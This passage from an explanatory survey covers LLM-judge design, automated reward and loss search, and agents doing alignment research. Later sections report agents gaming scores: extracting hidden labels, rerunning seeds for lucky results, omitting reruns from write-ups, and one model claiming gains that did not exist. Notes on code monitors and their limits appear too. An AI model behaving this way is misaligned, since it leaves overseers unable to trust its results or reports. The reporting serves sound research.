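| Output format | a letter for the better answer, a score from 0 to 10, true or false for each criterion |
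| Examples | none, or up to about ten graded answers |
| Temperature | from 0 (nearly repeatable) to 1 (varied) |
| Order of answers | one order, or both orders averaged |
| Number of samples | one verdict, or the average of up to 20 |
| Threshold | the score an answer needs to pass, or the lead it needs to win |

Developers often run comparisons in both orders because many judges favour whichever answer comes first. They also have to decide what happens when the judge's output is unreadable. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) sets its judge's temperature to 0.1, requires a score for each criterion in a fixed format, and gives zero reward if the output doesn't follow it. The paper had not yet measured how often this judge agreed with people.

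*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) compared several judge prompts and several ways of showing the judge the agent's history, testing them on 296 task attempts that people had marked as successes or failures. The best judge saw all the screens and actions, and it matched the human label on 90% of English tasks and 89% of Chinese ones. This judge then provided the reward for reinforcement learning.

### A search over 4,480 judges

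In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched over most of these parts together. Their judges compare two answers to the same prompt. Each judge uses one of seven open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, one of four temperatures, and judgments either from one answer order or averaged over both orders, for a total of 56 combinations.

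The prompt can ask for the verdict in one of five formats: a letter, a five-step scale, a score from 0 to 10 for each answer, a single number between 0 and 1, or scores on five criteria such as clarity. It can also include a worked example, ask the judge for its own answer, ask for an explanation, or require JSON output. These four yes-or-no choices and five formats make 80 prompts, which gives 56 × 80 = 4,480 judges. The search did not vary the number of samples or the threshold.

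The search had two objectives, agreement with people and cost. Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the judge's verdict matches a person's vote. Salinas and colleagues measured it on 6,548 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, selected for their specific, demanding prompts. They used 3,548 for the search and held out 3,000 for the final test. Random guessing scores 33%, because a vote can go to either answer or be a tie.

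Many developers instead check whether a judge ranks whole models in the same order as people do. This measure was noisier than agreement with individual votes. With 6,500 verdicts each, Qwen judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.88, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, so rank correlation could not distinguish them. Their agreement with individual votes was 48% and 50%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

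Cost is the number of tokens a judge reads and writes, multiplied by a price per token based on GPU rental. The search should include cost because money spent on a long explanation could pay for a larger model instead.

This multi-fidelity search had three rounds, with fewer judges and more comparisons in each:

| Round | Judges | Comparisons per judge | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | 400 | 1,792,000 |
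| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,440,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 3,548 | 1,419,200 |

With two objectives, there is no single order in which to drop judges, so Salinas and colleagues used non-dominated sorting. One judge dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. Suppose judge A has 48% agreement at $0.50 per thousand verdicts, B has 45% at $0.20, and C has 44% at $0.40. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B form the top layer. The software then sets them aside and repeats the process to find the next layer. Within a layer, it favours judges spread across the range of costs.

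With 400 comparisons, an agreement of 45% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the first round could easily rank a good judge too low. Keeping more than a quarter of the candidates reduces the chance of discarding a good judge.

### How the title's 1/1000 adds up

The three rounds took 4,651,200 verdicts. At 0.6 seconds each on an H100 chip rented for $2.79 an hour, that comes to about $2,200. In the usual method, each judge compares 20 models with a baseline on all 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Salinas and colleagues put the price at $25 per model, so testing 4,480 judges this way would cost $2.24 million, roughly a thousand times as much.

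The cost ratio is the product of three factors. Dropping weak judges early reduces the number of verdicts by a factor of 3.4. Measuring agreement with votes takes 3,548 verdicts per judge instead of 10,000, a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor, about 107, comes from the difference in price per verdict. The $25 estimate assumes a GPT-4 judge at five cents a verdict, while the open models cost about a twentieth of a cent. All 4,480 candidates use open models, so testing them would not have required paying GPT-4 prices. At equal prices, the method costs about a tenth as much as the usual one. The estimate also leaves out the human votes, which came from a public dataset.

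### Which settings mattered

Salinas and colleagues counted how often each option appeared among the 100 judges with the highest agreement in the first round. The choice of model mattered most. Larger models were generally better, and Llama 3.1 did better than Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2. The output format mattered almost as much, and the best format was a separate score from 0 to 10 for each answer. Averaging the results over both orders of the answers also helped, while higher temperatures made judges worse. A worked example helped large models but made small ones worse, and requiring JSON made little difference.

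Asking the judge for an explanation or for its own answer lowered agreement, although developers often add these requests to make it more careful. The models in the search date from 2024, and Salinas and colleagues caution that the results might differ for models trained to reason before answering.

They then tested the judge with the highest agreement from each of three size classes on data that the search had not used. PandaLM and JudgeLM in the table are models that other teams fine-tuned for judging.

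| Judge | Agreement, held-out Arena votes | Agreement, PandaLM test set | Rank correlation with Arena scores | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 42% | 60% | 0.50 | – |
| PandaLM-7B | 38% | 62% | – | $6.00 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 42% | – | – | $8.60 |
| Arena-Hard's judge, with GPT-4o mini | 50% | – | – | $1.20 |
| Arena-Hard's judge, with GPT-4 | – | – | 0.90 | $50.00 |
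| Tuned, under 10 billion parameters | 45% | 67% | 0.81 | $0.21 |
| Tuned, medium | 47% | 78% | 0.93 | $0.48 |
| Tuned, large | 49% | 76% | 0.86 | $0.48 |

Agreement with Arena votes has a standard error of about one point, so the large tuned judge roughly matches Arena-Hard's judge at 40% of the cost. The tuned judges also did well on PandaLM's test set, where GPT-4 scored 67%. The rank correlations come from only 20 models and are too uncertain to show whether the tuned judges are better or worse than GPT-4.

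None of these tests ran the same open models with an ordinary prompt, so they don't show how much the search itself added. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge that reached 50% in the earlier noise test used a default prompt. That test drew comparisons at random instead of selecting demanding prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that tuning beats a sensible default by much. In the first round, results for the same model varied widely between prompts, so the search at least avoids bad ones.

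### Optimizing the prompt

Salinas and colleagues could test every prompt because they had only 80. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) searched 12,960 possible prompts with only 71 tests. Its judge grades one text at a time on one quality, such as coherence. The prompts vary in eight ways: the scoring scale, the number of examples, the source of the criteria, the use of a reference answer, whether an explanation comes before or after the score, two kinds of self-written grading guide, and the order of the prompt's parts. *HPSS* selects prompts by the rank correlation between the judge's grades and human grades.

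The search starts from a standard prompt and changes one factor at a time, which takes 21 tests. The results give each option an advantage *A*, an estimate of how much it raises the correlation compared with the average option for the same factor. The software keeps the best prompts and usually changes one factor in each, switching to option *j* with probability

$$P(j)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[A_j-A_{\text{current}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{M_j}}\right]\right)$$

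where *t* is the number of steps so far, *M_j* is how often option *j* has appeared, and τ sets how strongly the search favours promising options. The square root gives rarely tried options a better chance. At other times, the software jumps to the untested prompt whose options have the highest total advantage, so that the search doesn't get stuck near its starting point.

Each test updates the estimates. Suppose a 1–5 scale has an advantage of 0.01, and one earlier trial gave a 1–10 scale an advantage of 0.02. If switching to the 1–10 scale raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.54, the new estimate of its advantage is 0.54 − (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.05. Averaging this with the earlier 0.02 gives 0.035. The software then shifts the advantages of all the scales so that they average zero.

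On held-out texts, the optimized prompts raised the correlation by an average of 29.4% over the starting prompt. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the correlation rose from 0.432 to 0.564 for summaries and from 0.562 to 0.740 for dialogue. A simple greedy search with the same number of tests reached 0.531 and 0.668, so 60 to 75% of the gain did not depend on the specific search method. One search cost about $8, and the method still worked with around 100 human-graded texts per dataset.

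The best options depended on the judge. Ten examples tended to help GPT-4o-mini but hurt Qwen2.5-14B. Both judges did best on average without a reference answer, and both did badly with a 1–3 scale. A prompt tuned to grade one quality often worked for the same quality in another dataset. For example, a prompt tuned to grade the relevance of stories scored 0.556 on the relevance of summaries, compared with 0.451 for the starting prompt.

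Other methods rewrite the judge's prompt instead of choosing from a list. In GEPA, a language model reads cases that the judge got wrong and proposes a revised prompt, and GEPA keeps the prompts that do well on different subsets of the examples. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded the prompt of a model that reviews another agent's tool calls from 358 tokens to 1,599, and the agent's scores on two kinds of task rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points. Long, specific prompts can overfit when labels are scarce. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after optimization, but the test had only ten questions.

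A tuned prompt can also go out of date. The judge stays the same, but the answers it grades change, and its agreement with people falls. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge drift and presents software that re-optimizes the prompt on a schedule or when recent errors pass a limit. In tests on 500-turn streams of shopping conversations, repeated optimization recovered performance after drift, but no optimizer or schedule was best in every setting. RLHF causes this kind of drift because training is meant to change the policy's answers. However, a training run would not have a human label for every turn, as the shopping tests did.

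### What agreement with people measures

Kleinkop and colleagues also point out that a judge's agreement with people should be read against how often people agree with one another. Take the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, and suppose that in every pair most people would prefer one answer, which each labeller picks independently with probability *q*. Two labellers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and setting this to 0.73 gives *q* ≈ 0.84. Even a judge that always picked the majority's answer would match a single labeller only 84% of the time. For a judge that picks it with probability *a*,

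$$\text{agreement}=aq+(1-a)(1-q)\approx 0.16+0.68\,a$$

A judge that is really five points more accurate than another therefore appears only 3.4 points better. Random disagreement like this makes judges harder to tell apart but doesn't change their order, and more labels can compensate for it.

More labels don't correct for preferences the labellers share. If voters tend to prefer longer answers, a judge can raise its agreement by favouring length, and extra votes only make the search more likely to choose that judge. Picking the longer answer matched 60% of the labels in PandaLM's test set, not far behind GPT-4's 67%. Salinas and colleagues found that judges with higher agreement changed their verdicts less often when the order of answers was swapped, but they warn that their search may have worsened other biases, including a preference for length. A length bias adds some error to a ranking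 of finished models, but a policy in training can exploit it by writing longer and longer answers.

### Tuned judges as training rewards

The best evidence on how a judge's configuration affects training comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They varied three of the judge's settings one at a time and trained policies with each version of the judge. The two policies had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the two judges had 3 and 20 billion. The tasks were medical and scientific questions with a list of criteria for each answer. A stronger model graded the trained policies on four test sets, which made 16 comparisons per setting.

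A judge that scored each criterion from 0 to 10 trained a better policy than one that answered true or false in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. Yet the stronger judge was less accurate with the 0–10 scale in all four settings where the team measured accuracy. The team thinks the 0–10 scale trained better because it produced fewer ties. True-or-false verdicts often gave different answers the same reward, which left GRPO less to learn from. A search that ranked these judges by accuracy would have chosen the true-or-false format, which usually trained a worse policy.

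Accuracy and the policy's score conflicted less for the other two settings. Asking for all the verdicts in one call saved money but usually lowered both. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons and was also the most accurate order in five of eight cases. Most differences in policy scores were small, often one or two points. The reference labels for accuracy came from a vote of three language models, so the study doesn't measure agreement with people.

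Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a larger conflict between judge accuracy and policy quality in creative writing. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter judge on votes for Reddit stories and treated its verdicts as ground truth. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it, some that reasoned before giving a verdict and some that answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the researchers used each judge to train a policy with DPO on new pairs of stories, the judges that answered at once produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

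A more accurate version of the same judge also did not always train a better policy. Over 300 steps of training, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final one.

These results depend heavily on the judge used as ground truth. That judge answered without reasoning first, which may have favoured policies trained with judges that did the same. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the eight settings, it preferred those from policies trained with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of those two settings, 94% of these policies' stories began with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

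No published search appears to have ranked judge configurations by how well the policies trained with them perform. Zhang and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues compared a few versions, but neither team used the results to search for better ones. Other teams train policies only after choosing the judge's criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) evolves written criteria, and policies trained with the finished ones led on 13 of 15 measures. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that the strongest test would be to train a separate policy with each judge, but it instead tests the judges by having them pick the best of several answers.

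*EvoRS* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues, comes closest to such a search. Every five training steps, an AI agent reads the policy's recent answers and rewards, looks for faults, and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way the scores are combined. The software applies each proposal to the same recent answers and keeps the one that best corrects the fault without disturbing rewards that were already sound. The trained policy beat the starting one by 2.1 points on a writing benchmark and 4.8 on roleplay, larger gains than four other reward methods produced. This process keeps the judge suited to the policy's current answers, but it never trains a policy with each proposal to compare the results.

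Compute doesn't rule out that test for a short list of judges. The search by Salinas and colleagues used about 775 GPU-hours. An average run in the AutoPipe experiments took 4.5 GPU-hours, so the same compute would train about 170 small policies, or somewhat fewer once the judge's own running time is included. A developer could narrow thousands of judges to the 20 or 30 that agree most with people, discard any that often give the policy's answers tied scores, and train a policy with each of the rest.

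## Can software invent a reward or a training method?

Almost every search so far has chosen from options that people supplied, such as a range of learning rates or a pool of reward models. A language model can also write new options, including reward functions in code and training losses. The best of these have often beaten hand-written ones, but most are worse, so the approach needs a fast and reliable way to find the good ones. Robot simulators provide one, but language model training often doesn't.

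### Reward code for simulated robots

In robotics, a reward is often a short program that reads positions and speeds from a simulator. Rewarding only success works poorly for hard tasks, because a robot hand that drops a pen on every attempt always scores zero and gets no hint about what to change. Researchers therefore add partial credit, such as points for keeping the fingers near the pen. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards suboptimal.

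Eureka hands the trial and error to GPT-4. It looks for the reward program

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}\;F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

where 𝒜(*R*) is the policy that training produces with reward *R*, and *F* is a fitness function, a measure of success that people supply. This is the outer loop of an RLHF pipeline with *F* as the selection score, except that *R* can be any program. Each round has four steps:

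1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. The software trains a policy with each one that runs, and measures its fitness.
3. It writes a summary of how fitness and each part of the best reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revisions of the best reward.

A search lasts five rounds, and GPT-4 writes a batch of 16 reward functions in each round. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so GPT-4 wrote 400 reward functions for each task. Writing in batches makes it likely that at least one program in each round will run. If each program independently had a 75% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is 1%.

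The summary in step 3 helps because a fitness score shows that a reward failed but not why. In one example, the reward for turning an object in a robot hand included the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, so the hand got more reward by staying away from the object. The revision replaced the distance with a term that grows as the fingertips get closer, and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

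Eureka's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52%. The comparison slightly favoured the experts, because the training settings had been tuned for their rewards.

Eureka builds only on the best reward from the previous round, so it can spend a whole search polishing an idea with little potential. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, where each branch is a revision of the one above it. The language model can change a reward's structure or its weights, borrow parts from other successful rewards, reason about the history of a branch, or try something deliberately different. To decide which reward to revise next, the software moves down the tree, choosing at each level the child *c* of parent *p* with the highest value of

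$$\frac{Q_c-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_p+1)}{N_c}}+v_c\right)$$

*Q* reflects the fitness of a reward and its descendants, and *N* counts visits. The term *v_c* is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. This estimate helps early in the search, when every candidate has a fitness near zero. The weight λ shrinks over the search.

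Suppose a parent has 20 visits. One child has a rescaled *Q* of 0.9 and 12 visits, and another has a rescaled *Q* of 0.5 and two visits. Leaving out *v_c*, the totals at λ = 0.5 are 1.26 and 1.37, so the software explores the second child, which has fewer visits. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.97 and 0.67, so it returns to the first, which has the higher *Q*.

With GPT-4o writing 80 rewards per task, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on seven tasks, compared with 2.00 for Eureka. On this scale, an expert-written reward scores 1 and training directly on the success measure scores 0. More than half of RF-Agent's average comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The expert reward for that task was barely better than the success measure, so even modest gains produce very large scores. Without that task, the averages are about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka. The tree search made more difference with the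 smaller GPT-4o mini, where RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka averaged 0.63, which is worse than the expert-written rewards. RF-Agent also did well on ten harder tasks with two robot hands, although it was allowed up to 512 rewards per task there.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated training takes a lot of compute. An average run in the AutoPipe experiments took 4.5 GPU-hours, so training a small language model with each of 80 rewards would take about 360. A simulator also measures exactly how far the cabinet door opened, but no such measurement exists for the quality of an essay.

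### When the software also defines success

Eureka and RF-Agent still need people to supply the fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system meant to remove that requirement. It starts from a written description of the robot and the task. One language model agent proposes a way to measure success, and another turns the proposal into code that scores and ranks the trained policies. The system does this three times and picks the best reward in each round by a vote among the three resulting programs.

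Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole search ten times per task and measured the results with their own metrics, which they did not give to LEARN-Opt. The table shows performance on random seeds not used in the search. The last column shows the results when people supplied the success measure.

| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | Average with a human measure |
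|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot: speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Opening a cabinet: success | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The average LEARN-Opt run did worse than the hand-written reward on all five tasks, as did the average Eureka run in the same experiment. The best of ten LEARN-Opt runs beat the hand-written reward on four tasks, but the researchers used their own metrics to identify that run. LEARN-Opt chooses among candidates within a run, but in this experiment it did not choose among the ten finished rewards, so someone without a trusted measure of success would not have known which to keep.

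Supplying a human measure of success helped considerably on the quadcopter and four-legged robot tasks and made almost no difference on the humanoid and cabinet tasks. On the pole task, the average was worse with it. A good success measure is therefore not always enough. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's near-total failure on the cabinet task to source code that described the task poorly.

### New losses for preference training

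The same loop can search for the loss function used to train a language model on preferences. DPO's loss is −log σ(*m*), or equivalently log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), where *m* is again the margin by which training has moved the policy towards the preferred answer. Many other functions would also push *m* upwards. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write about 100 candidates as code. The software checked that each one ran, used it in place of DPO's loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, and reported the result to GPT-4 before the next proposal. The selection score came from MT-Bench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 also grades the answers.

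The team named its favourite DiscoPOP. It blends DPO's loss with an exponential one, and the mix depends on the margin:

$$f(m)=(1-s)\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)+s\,e^{-m},\qquad s=\sigma(m/\tau)$$

When the policy favours the wrong answer, *s* is close to 0 and the DPO part dominates. This avoids the larger penalty of an exponential loss, which is 7.4 at *m* = −2, compared with 2.1 for the DPO loss.

Strangely, the blend also increases with *m* over a short range. With τ = 0.05, the loss is 0.79 at *m* = −0.1, rises to 0.88 at *m* = 0.05, and falls to 0.61 at *m* = 0.5. Because training lowers the loss, it pushes the model towards the rejected answer for pairs in the range where the loss is rising. Every pair starts in that range, at *m* = 0, so the first push is in the wrong direction. Human designers normally choose convex losses, which cannot rise and then fall, but models trained with this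 one did well.

The next table compares the search's own score with the score on AlpacaEval 2, a held-out test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. The two DPO rows are separate models trained with the same loss.

| Loss | MT-Bench (used in the search) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by the team | 7.888 | 11.23% |
| DPO, public model | 7.810 | 11.99% |
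| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15% |

All seven new losses beat DPO on MT-Bench, but only three did on AlpacaEval. The search's winner, DBAQL, scored below both DPO models on AlpacaEval. Its lead on MT-Bench was 0.09 points, hardly more than the 0.08 between the two DPO models, so its first place may have been luck. A fully automatic search would have returned DBAQL. Lu and colleagues singled out DiscoPOP after seeing the held-out results, so its 13.21% win rate is slightly inflated. Each win rate has a standard error of about one point. When the benchmark corrects for answer length, DiscoPOP's win rate is 14.78% and the public DPO model's is 14.73%.

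### Rubrics as reward programs

For open-ended text, the closest thing to reward code is a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. If criterion *i* has weight *w_i* and the judge gives the answer a mark *s_i* between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A language model can write the criteria and weights for each prompt. For a question about a headache, it might give a weight of 3 to listing the symptoms that need urgent care and 1 to using plain language. An answer that only lists the symptoms scores 0.75.

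*RubricArmor* and *EvoRS*, described earlier, trained better policies with criteria that software had written or revised. Unlike Eureka, neither trained a policy with each candidate to compare them. A rubric also leaves more room for error than reward code, because a language model has to interpret every criterion, and a policy can learn to satisfy a criterion's wording without doing what it was meant to reward (covered later).

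### Training a strong model from a weak one's labels

In the experiments so far, the language model wrote one component and fixed software did the rest. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, agents planned and ran the research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

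The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. In the main task, the strong model had to pick the better of two chat answers, which is also what a reward model does. The agents' selection score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the method}-\text{accuracy of the weak model}}{\text{accuracy with true labels}-\text{accuracy of the weak model}}$$

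If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on true labels, a method that reaches 75% without them has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code, and could submit predictions without limit to a server that scored them against hidden labels. The researchers gave each agent a different, vague direction to start from, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached a PGR almost triple that of the researchers. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer test an idea in a small experiment before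 committing to a full run.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak model's labels as noisy evidence and combines them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the weak model, which is right 60% of the time on such pairs, chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61$$

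The strong model trains on these revised probabilities, and the software then uses the strong model's improved predictions to re-estimate the weak model's error rates. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the strong model's internal activations that separates better answers from worse ones, and averages the predictions of 16 trained copies. Some of its advantage may come from the averaging.

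### How well those methods transferred

The researchers then tested two of the best methods on new datasets, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. This method relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

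A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The trial used the method based on Bayes' rule, not the one that reached 0.97. Claude Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, possibly because the team asked for a single letter, A or B, with no reasoning first. The trial provides little evidence about the other methods, but it shows how much a method can depend on the models used to find it.

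The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the weak model.
- In coding, they ran the programs against tests to see which worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had written them, since some groups contained more correct solutions.
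- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the hidden label.

Limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. It used the chat task for the main result because that task was harder to game, but the agents still had unlimited access to its test score. Some of the 0.97 may therefore reflect repeated selection on the same test. The transfer to mathematics is better evidence that the top method works.

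### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had stronger protections. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

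Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the software calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. The geometric mean makes it hard to score well by improving only the easiest benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%, and a method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero.

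The agents submitted trained models without seeing any test questions. A monitor read their code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result, so they could not invent a justification afterwards.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with Petri, an automated auditor. Searches that used only one benchmark did not generalize in this way.

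Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. This compares the best of many agent attempts with a typical human one. Anthropic puts Claude's lead over the best human proposal on deception at 20%.

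The people also could not see a result and try again, so Chen and colleagues say the study is not a direct comparison of people and agents. They add that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result. The study does show that an agent costing about $4 an hour can test far more ideas than a researcher paid $150 an hour.

Much of the agents' work was refining existing methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. When the researchers required more novel methods, one of the two winning methods did much better in the Petri audits and the other did worse.

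The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. Most of these were attempts to rerun the same model until noise produced a higher score. Only one reached the top three for its failure, and none won. However, the monitors used the same model as the agents, and they would be less useful against an agent that hid its intentions.

Damage to other abilities is a more immediate concern. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, but their tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning. Agents can't use this approach on a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

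In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, raised the model's Petri score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated because this experiment used Petri scores to select the best dataset, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent test.

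### A test against a recent human invention

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got much weaker results when it asked agents to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to develop a new post-training technique that improved on a strong baseline. Epoch then compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

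On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and the figure drops to 15% when the comparison uses equal running time and counts only the parts that met the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. The write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new, so people had to check every claim.

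Newer models whose training data probably covered SDPO did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several poor results, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

### Why the results differ so much

Computing time doesn't explain the gap. In the August study, 150 methods at 30 minutes each used about 75 GPU-hours of training per failure, one-fortieth of the GPU-hours each model had in Epoch's test.

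The percentages measure different things. In Epoch's test, 100% meant matching a human invention that had already proved successful. The April baseline was a week of tuning older methods, and the August baseline was a set of unrefined ideas. An agent could easily beat either baseline and still fall far short of SDPO.

Anthropic's tasks also left more room for improvement. Chen and colleagues chose models that could improve a lot on each failure. In the April study, the strong model could already do much of the task, and the agents had to find a way to bring that ability out. Epoch's agents, by contrast, started from a baseline that other researchers had already worked hard to improve.

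Quick and exact scoring helped Anthropic's agents too. Each training run took under two hours in April and half an hour in August, and a separate program scored each one. An agent could test a guess, see it fail and try another the same day. Reinforcement learning runs usually take longer, which leaves fewer chances to learn from failure, and small gains in them are hard to tell from noise. A clear target alone was not enough, since Epoch's agents also had a number to improve.

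The studies also differed in how they credited luck and existing ideas. Epoch excluded gains from reruns and discounted existing ideas. Anthropic's agents could build on published methods, and in the August study they began by surveying the literature. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing that survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure for the April study, and that most alignment problems are less tidy. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly says that benchmarks for AI research mostly test narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that where results are hard to check, automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents aren't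 trying to deceive anyone.

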